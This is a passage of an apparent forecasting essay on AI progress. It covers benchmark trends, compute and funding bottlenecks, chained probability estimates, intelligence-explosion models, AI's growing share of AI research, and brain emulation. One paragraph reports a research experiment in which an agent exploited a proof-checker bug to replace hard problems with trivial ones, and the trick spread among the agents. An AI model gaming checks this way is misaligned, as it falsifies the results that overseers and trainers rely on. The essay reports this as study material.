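METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human professional, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. QbitAI reported the 97.6% score in September 2026, on a revised version of the set. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Its latest score comes from Anthropic's announcement of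 Fable 5.2.

Much of the difference in smoothness comes from how each measure works. A single test has a floor and a ceiling. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a once-popular multiple-choice test, rose from 32.4% for GPT-2, barely better than guessing, to 86.4% for GPT-4. They then rose slowly to about 90% and stopped, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Even if the models had improved steadily, their scores would have risen slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off.

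Epoch AI's statistical model makes this precise. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

If all the projects in the Remote Labor Index were equally hard, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean ability had increased by 3.3 units on a log-odds scale. Another 3.3 units would bring the score to about 95%. On the same scale, models gained about 6.6 units on FrontierMath in roughly the same time. A score of 41.3% is a good deal closer to the top than it looks, although the next rise on the Remote Labor Index will probably be slower than this calculation implies, because real projects vary in difficulty.

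The index avoids floors and ceilings by adding harder tests as models master the old ones, which makes it smoother than any of its parts. This smoothness can hide changes that matter to users. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 177.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, but Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects. A project is worth paying for only if all of it is good enough, so a small gain in general ability can make many more projects worth paying for at once.

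METR's task lengths look smooth on a logarithmic scale. Going from 30 seconds to 12 hours takes about ten and a half doublings, or one every four and a half months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but this changes the doubling time only to between 3.6 and 5.1 months, so the trend is much more certain than the current level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

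Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. He compares the charts with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can reliably finish there are far shorter than in the charts, and that at OpenAI their length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to reading "12 hours" literally, but weaker evidence of a slowdown, since four months is a short period and the lengths were still growing.

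### What the methods share

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all run on the same chips. Developers can move chips from one method to another when one disappoints, as they did after 2024, but a chip shortage slows every method, so having several doesn't protect against it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) predicts that if China invaded Taiwan, the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips.

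China's own chips give it only a little independence so far. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

Part of the recent growth also came from reserves that developers can use only once. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or almost fivefold a year. This was possible because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI. Developers also had huge amounts of existing digital text. As these reserves run down, growth will depend more on building new factories and producing new data.

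Memory chips are already scarce. In December 2026 Android Authority reported an estimate from market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available capacity, which has raised phone and computer prices. Power is another shared need. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

In mid-2026 Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model requires, and named just two, OpenAI and Anthropic, as setting the pace. If investors lost confidence in those two, they would probably cut funding for every method at once. The table of growth rates above covers only a mild version of this risk, in which spending stops growing but does not fall.

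The developers may also choose to slow down together. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass them until they can monitor their models better. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. An agreed limit would be a common cause that the developers created deliberately. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to use smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. His objection depends on the methods being able to partly replace each other, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

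### Researchers betting on something else

The leading companies also share many ideas. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) warn against treating the present approach as inevitable, because today's models reflect particular choices about training, business and infrastructure. A few well-known researchers have abandoned that approach or never adopted it.

One of their main reasons is that language models need so much data. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a person hears and reads the equivalent of about 200 million tokens (words or fragments of words) by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. François Chollet, who has argued since 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, says that developers can "buy" performance on a task with enough data and practice. In 2025 he co-founded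 a company, Ndea, to build systems that might learn from a handful of examples by writing short programs to explain them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, argues that predicting text is a poor way to learn how the physical world behaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds *world models*, which learn a simplified internal picture of their surroundings and predict what will happen in it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models mostly stop learning once their training ends. He wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

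Confident claims about what language models can't do have often been wrong. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, critics used to say that such models could think only in a single pass, which stopped being true when models learned to produce and revise long chains of reasoning. The difference in data remains, but developers have so far worked around it by producing more data. They have also borrowed from critics such as Sutton by training models on the results of the models' own attempts, which goes part of the way toward what he recommends. Solar manufacturers are similarly adding perovskite to silicon instead of replacing the silicon.

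These alternatives give the field some protection because they don't depend on text prediction being the right place to start. They would help much less in a shortage of chips or money, since most of them are also neural networks and rely on many of the same investors. Neural networks survived decades of scarce funding because they needed only a few academics and a small budget. The new approaches could survive the same way, but a long period on small budgets would still count as a stall.

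### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their very low forecast by treating AI as a chain instead of a set of routes. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Their question was whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten things that all had to happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

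| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Cut running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
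| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. Even if every step had a 79% chance, the total would be only about 10%. They also anticipate the objection that a chain leaves out parallel routes, and reply that their steps describe results, not methods. The reply is mostly fair, because any algorithm that worked would satisfy the first step, so that 60% should already account for the number of routes.

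It is harder to judge how far success at one step should raise the chances of the next. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with an 80% chance of success at every step, or hard, with a 35% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%. The correct chance of succeeding at all ten is 5.4%, because each success is evidence that AI is one of the easier problems. After nine successes, the forecaster should put the chance of the tenth at about 80%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did take earlier successes into account in some of their estimates, raising those for chip factories, for example, and lowering the chance of avoiding war. But the full adjustment is very hard to make by intuition.

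Steps can also share a cause. For example, more efficient algorithms would reduce both the running cost and the number of chips the world needs to build.

Events since 2023 have changed some of the inputs. The 40% estimate for fast learning was based on the worry that many skills take humans years of sequential practice, and that AI would need new ways to practise in parallel. Reinforcement learning now lets AI make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task in parallel, though mainly where a computer can check the results. A company can also copy a trained model, so only one copy has to learn slowly. Raising the probabilities of the first two steps to 95% and 90% still brings the total to only 1.4%.

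The step on running costs matters more, because it was given a 16% chance, so passing it would multiply the overall probability by about six. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and that hardware would improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. They were very unsure how much computing the software would need. Software has improved quickly since then. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 100,000-fold improvement would take a little over eight years. They also cite studies in which the price of reaching a given test score fell between 5-fold and 13-fold a year.

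These figures make the 16% chance for running costs look too low, but they describe tasks that AI can already do, and the work it can't yet do may need much larger models. Raising that chance to 80% would bring the total to 7%, and raising the chance for chips and power to 80% as well would bring it to 12%, just inside the range of 10% to 45% that the contest's own panel had given.

Nothing since 2023 justifies raising the estimates for regulation and deliberate delay. A six-week pause makes little difference to meeting a 2043 deadline, but the leading developers are now discussing limits that could last much longer.

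The forecast is also stricter in one respect than a forecast of superintelligence, because it requires robots. A system that outperformed every scientist and engineer but had no robots to work with would not qualify. Without the robot step, the revised 12% would be about 21%.

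## From human-level AI to superintelligence: several routes or one decisive step

A forecast for human-level AI leaves open what happens afterwards. AI might keep improving through small gains on several routes, or a single step might take it from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. Genewein and colleagues describe the first possibility in detail but don't rule out the second.

This definition sets a high bar for superintelligence. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

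### Four routes

*Scaling* means continuing what developers already do, with more computing power, larger models and more data. It is the only route with a long enough record to extrapolate from, but nobody knows how much each increase will improve ability. Chess engines owe much of their strength to good rules of thumb about which moves are worth considering, as well as to computing power. Without such rules, a search would run out of computing power long before it reached their level.

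*New paradigms* would replace the current approach instead of adding to it, for example with chips that imitate neurons or systems that learn mainly by acting and not from text. Genewein and colleagues consider such changes nearly impossible to forecast, but expect researchers to look harder for them if scaling stops yielding progress. This route is a useful backup because it would attract more money and staff if other routes stalled.

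*Collectives* are large groups of human-level AI agents that work together like a company or a market. Developers could copy an agent almost instantly. The group might also need few layers of management, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. The main uncertainty is how much of its work a group can divide. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, a million agents can finish it no more than ten times as fast as one agent. Genewein and colleagues add that today's groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

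Recursive improvement can take several forms. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can produce better training data, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A group of agents can also specialise, then use the time it saves to specialise further. Weak versions of recursive improvement already exist, but nobody knows whether the process would accelerate sharply or taper off.

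Genewein and colleagues expect progress on all four routes at once, at different speeds. They think gains on one route may boost the others, so that the gains multiply rather than just add up. The future may therefore look more like a series of large changes than a single change when human-level AI arrives. They also doubt that AI would stop at exactly human level, because that would require several obstacles to all be hard limits. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before human level or to pass it fairly smoothly.

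### What would slow each route

Four routes protect against a stall only if different things block them. Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible frictions and name the likeliest ones for each route. The ratings below are a judgement based on that discussion:

| Friction | Scaling | New paradigms | Collectives | Recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
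| Money, chips or energy fall short | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Research gets harder | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| AI can't form new concepts | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Nobody can measure superhuman ability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Governments or developers slow AI on purpose | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |

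AI itself could offset some of these frictions. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI could do the research, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Those researchers would still need chips and time for their experiments.

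The friction about new concepts comes from a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, that AI trained on human writing can recombine human ideas but not discover fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, the paper argues, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Recent results make this barrier look less solid. The paper's examples include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. But mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas physicists have to wait for experiments to test a new theory.

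Measurement matters most for recursive improvement, because each round depends on reliably telling which changes are better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. If developers had trained the next generation on those scores, they would have rewarded cheating.

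New paradigms look like the most independent of the four routes. Scaling would be much less effective if data ran out, if neural networks proved insufficient or if AI couldn't form new concepts, but a new paradigm might remove any of these obstacles. Scaling and collectives are much less independent of each other, because both need the same data centres. Developers could move chips between them, as they can between today's training methods, but a shortage would slow both.

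Recursive improvement is hardly a separate route. Automated researchers would work on better training methods, new paradigms and better ways to organise agents, so they would mainly speed up the other three routes. They also can't take over the research until another route has produced AI that is good enough at it. Counting recursive improvement as a fourth route therefore overstates the protection that having several routes provides.

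Funding also links the routes. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted that AI revenues don't cover the industry's capital spending and called recursive improvement a key part of the case for investing. If investors are paying for chips because they expect AI to improve itself, disappointing progress on that route could also reduce funding for scaling and collectives.

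A ban on self-improving AI would leave the other routes to superintelligence open. The American congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill for such a ban in September 2026, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report. A limit on computing power would slow most of the other routes, but might not slow a new paradigm that needed little computing power.

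### The argument from a missing idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that superintelligence would probably arrive suddenly. He thought a small team might find the few deep insights behind general intelligence, and that its system could then rewrite itself and overtake the rest of the world in weeks or less. He drew part of his evidence from evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet only humans have gone to the Moon.

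A related argument is that research is a search through separate designs, in which half of a crucial idea may be worth nothing. Someone trying codes on a four-digit lock may need 10,000 attempts, and the first 9,000 failures bring no visible progress. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, 40 attempts would be enough. On this view, at least one essential part of intelligence is like the lock that doesn't click, where a partly correct answer gives no sign of progress.

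Training a neural network gives feedback on partial progress, because the error falls a little at a time. Most gains in efficiency have also come in small steps, but they improve a design that already works. Researchers looking for a replacement for that design get much less feedback, so a new paradigm seems the most likely source of a sudden jump.

Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that a capable mind needs much detailed knowledge as well as a good design. Developers also copy or buy what others invent, so one project would rarely get far ahead. He explained human success largely by culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned.

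Developments since then partly support both men. One general design, trained on almost everything, has outperformed collections of specialised programs, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But it took enormous amounts of data and money, and the leading companies have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would expect. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in August 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis no longer counted Google DeepMind among the frontier developers. By November, the Gemini 4 models had returned the company to that group. Such a quick recovery would have been unlikely if its rivals had held a decisive secret.

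AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines eleven arguments for a jump and finds none of them convincing. In response to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, it argues that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and a small change in the brain could therefore bring a large gain in those skills. AI developers work on these skills directly, so they should find the intermediate stages.

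Another of the eleven arguments is that anyone who builds one human-level system can quickly make a million copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of nearly all software. Copying can increase the effect of a jump in ability, but it can't cause one. For example, a new audio player doesn't transform the world when millions of people install it, because it is only slightly better than the one it replaces.

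AI Impacts also considers thresholds. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, and its value for money might not jump. Similarly, the first atomic bombs showed no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

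Several of these replies depend on large jumps being rare. When AI Impacts wrote them, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its later investigation found dozens more, so the rarity of jumps is now a weaker reason to dismiss one in AI. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on jumps being rare, but it works only if developers know roughly where the threshold is, because they can't spend in advance on an advantage that nobody expects.

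Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, similarly argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse but still extremely valuable. His testable version is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this gradual path would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, compared with about 3% today. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effect on output small until very late.

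Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find short-term predictions on which they disagreed. One was whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Using 8% and 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which would raise an undecided observer's confidence in his view only from 50% to 67%. Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point the year before, so the result wasn't a dramatic jump either.

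### When progress speeds itself up

Superintelligence could arrive suddenly through recursive improvement, even if reaching it doesn't depend on a missing idea. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could do all AI software research. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, so only the software improves.

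In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within eight months of the start, though physical limits would stop progress before then.

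The general version depends on a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

| *r* | Length of the second doubling | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
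|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 days | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 5 months |
| 2 | 22 days | 3 months |

Yudkowsky has compared recursive improvement to the first nuclear reactor, where a small adjustment turned a reaction that died out into one that sustained itself. The model behaves similarly. It has no sudden jumps, but a modest difference in *r* determines whether a gain takes months or decades.

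The evidence on *r* is thin. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of planning. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the researchers behind the historical gains had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which the model's automated researchers would not have. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range covers every row of the table.

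Holding chips fixed may reduce *r* in another way. Researchers in the past could make the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and these would run out at a fixed scale. But better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and automated researchers might plan experiments more carefully. In reality the number of chips would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely.

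Training time is a further obstacle, since a large model can take months to train. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each run took 75% as long as the one before. Training time would therefore delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as runs kept getting shorter. To shorten them, developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains for speed, which leaves less for making the models better.

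Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming chips stay fixed and nobody steps in to stop it. AI Impacts had earlier objected that positive feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate, but said a quantitative model could change its view. Eth and Davidson's model shows that an explosion is possible at values of *r* that researchers have measured in related fields, but it can't show that automated AI research would have such a value.

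### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the research work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

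The share of research work AI does differs from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was going twice as fast.

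Google's evidence is mixed. According to the Russian report, Google DeepMind found in October that there was no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of its working code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

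Google DeepMind's index of its models' abilities rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, about 30% faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few months of noisy scores could easily hide a modest speed-up, so the result is weak evidence against one, though it is better evidence against a large one. The company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

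In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave AI a larger role than the October report did, but the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the newer models may have benefited more. Xataka reports that in the same interview he said there had been no big sudden change, and that much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was also trying to justify $205 billion of spending on AI that year, so its executives had a reason to sound optimistic. The October report is the stronger evidence because it contains measurements.

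People still do much of the work that decides whether research succeeds. The Russian report says that Google's staff remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. A sceptic quoted by Der Spiegel (2026) likewise says that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve and have to check the results. But people's advantage in this work may be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

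Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the state of progress in October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI". A year later, AI was improving much larger parts of the next AI, but people still connected those parts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a full version of recursive improvement in which only computing power would limit the pace.

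### Smooth abilities and sudden effects

Both sides can be partly right, because a steady rise in ability can have sudden effects. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of research tasks each year and does them instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, AI takes over the last tasks, and human working speed no longer limits research.

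The example leaves out experiments, which would probably limit the pace well before then, but it still shows why the last tasks left to people matter so much. Anthropic's figure of 26% can rise less than fourfold, but the final part of that rise could have a larger effect than everything before it.

Conversely, a sudden gain in ability could have slow effects. An AI that designed a much better chip overnight would still need a factory to make it. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions and biological experiments take time, however quickly AI can think of them. A leap in AI's understanding of disease might take years to benefit patients.

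The debate is confusing partly because its participants focus on different things. AI Impacts looks for jumps in measured performance, Christiano tracks world output, and Yudkowsky mainly asks whether one system could overpower everyone else. Eth and Davidson say that the intelligence explosion they describe needs no jump in ability. A forecaster who follows small gains in test scores may therefore be right about how AI is improving and still be surprised by what it does.

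### What would tell the two views apart

If intelligence depends on one missing idea, the company that finds it should pull far ahead and stay there, even if rivals have more chips. If progress comes from many small ideas, competitors should usually catch up within months, as they have so far. A lead that kept growing for a year would be good evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though recursive improvement could produce such a lead without a missing idea.

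Economic growth would test Christiano's version of the gradual view. He expects AI to transform output before it reaches its full power, so several years of world growth near 19% would support him. Superintelligence that arrived while growth was still around 3% would count heavily against him. However, a clear result in Yudkowsky's favour might come too late to be useful.

The most direct test of an explosion is whether software keeps improving when computing power stops growing. A chip shortage or an agreed limit on computing could create this test by accident. If efficiency gains shrank soon after the supply of chips stopped growing, much of the past progress must have depended on extra hardware, and *r* would be lower than the historical estimates. Developers could run a similar test without a shortage by giving some research teams a fixed amount of computing power for a year. They would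 have to compare the teams' progress with the amount of research done, because adding thousands of AI researchers could speed up progress for a while even if *r* were below 1.

Current trends in test scores are much less useful, because both views allow for steady progress until AI can do nearly all of the research. Some people in the industry expect that point soon. According to the Russian report, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, or by about October 2027. If people still have to work on most of Google's code changes by then, the forecast will have been wrong. The theory behind it could still be right, because the theory predicts how progress would change after full automation, not when that will happen.

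## Other routes to superintelligence: brain emulation, genetic selection and brain–computer interfaces

A deep enough problem with AI could block all the routes from human-level AI to superintelligence at once. Bostrom's list also included routes that start from the human brain. These protect against a stall in AI only if they can keep progressing during it and reach superintelligence soon enough to matter.

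### Copying a brain

An emulation would reproduce the brain's workings without anyone having to understand why they produce intelligence. Researchers would preserve a dead brain and image it finely enough to show the *synapses*, the connections between neurons. Software would trace every neuron through the images, and a computer would run a model of the whole network. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the standard roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They thought emulation had a better-defined goal than AI, where nobody could clearly measure how far there was left to go.

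Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail the brain's fine workings stop mattering. For example, a programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits. If brains have no such level, emulation won't work. At a workshop in 2007, most experts expected the right level to lie somewhere between simple models of firing neurons and models that include the chemistry inside each cell. Running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second with the simple models and 10²⁵, ten million times as many, with the chemical ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the neurons' electrical behaviour is enough.

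Researchers have got much further with small animals than with large ones. These figures come mainly from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*:

| Animal | Neurons | Share of the brain imaged in enough detail to map its wiring | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
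| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% | Very few |

The newest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and took about a decade to make. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

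Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) calculates that to map a brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron must fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. The cost has halved about every five years since 1986. At that pace, it would take roughly another 70 years to fall from $100 to one cent.

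Extrapolating that trend may be too pessimistic, because most of the money went to people correcting the software's tracing errors. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025, cuts this work about 80-fold. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million.

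Simulation has also advanced, but without the data to make it accurate. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, and the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse's cortex, so the model's builders relied on general databases of cells and connections.

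The hardest remaining step is to work out how the neurons behave. A wiring map doesn't show how readily each neuron fires or how its connections change with experience. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years but still can't simulate the worm faithfully. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. The most lifelike attempt to emulate a fly is probably the one described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly walks toward food, grooms itself and eats, but its makers chose by hand how brain activity should move the body, and the model largely leaves out learning.

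For mammals, researchers probably can't record every neuron, so they will have to infer much of how neurons behave from dead tissue. Learning is even harder to infer, because imaging destroys the tissue and so can't show how a synapse changes over hours or days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo written with help from an AI model, calls this the critical uncertainty. It points out that drugs that slightly alter brain chemistry can noticeably change a person's memory and emotions, so a small error in the rules for learning might do the same to an emulation.

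The maps are therefore real progress, but mostly on the easier steps. Money alone may not be enough for the harder ones. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with about €1 billion, took on the earlier goal of simulating a rodent's brain. According to the website State of Brain Emulation 2025, the project produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

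Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. This assumes that researchers first succeed with a fly or a larval fish, and he says human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Even a perfect human emulation would only be as intelligent as a human. Reaching superintelligence would require running it very fast, running many copies or improving it. The memo estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 of today's leading AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. By its projection, all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to beat tens of thousands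 of experts, so each emulation would also have to use much less computing power.

### Could emulation arrive suddenly?

Grace's *Discontinuous paths* compares emulating a brain to picking the lock on advanced nanotechnology, and treats emulation as a possible exception to smooth progress. Better microscopes would bring researchers closer to an emulation without producing any intelligence, and the last improvement might produce a great deal at once.

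How suddenly brain emulation arrives depends on which capability comes last. If it is computing power, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and will improve gradually as chips get cheaper. If it is neuroscience, the necessary chips and brain maps may already exist, and one discovery about how neurons learn could quickly lead to thousands of working emulations. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible histories of the technology. The capability that held emulation back varied between histories, and in some, computers were far more powerful than emulation required by the time it worked.

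Neuroscience now looks more likely than computing to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, which supports Grace's argument. But the computing power to run an emulation would still cost $40,000 an hour. There is no large surplus of it yet, so an emulation that worked tomorrow would change little at first. A sudden effect becomes more likely the longer the neuroscience takes.

Even then, it probably wouldn't surprise people who follow the field. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that computers could run a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before a human one. A convincing digital mouse would be a clear warning, though it might have almost no economic value.

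### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A clinic can test a few cells from each embryo and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise intelligence. For ten embryos, the average gain in IQ points over a random choice is

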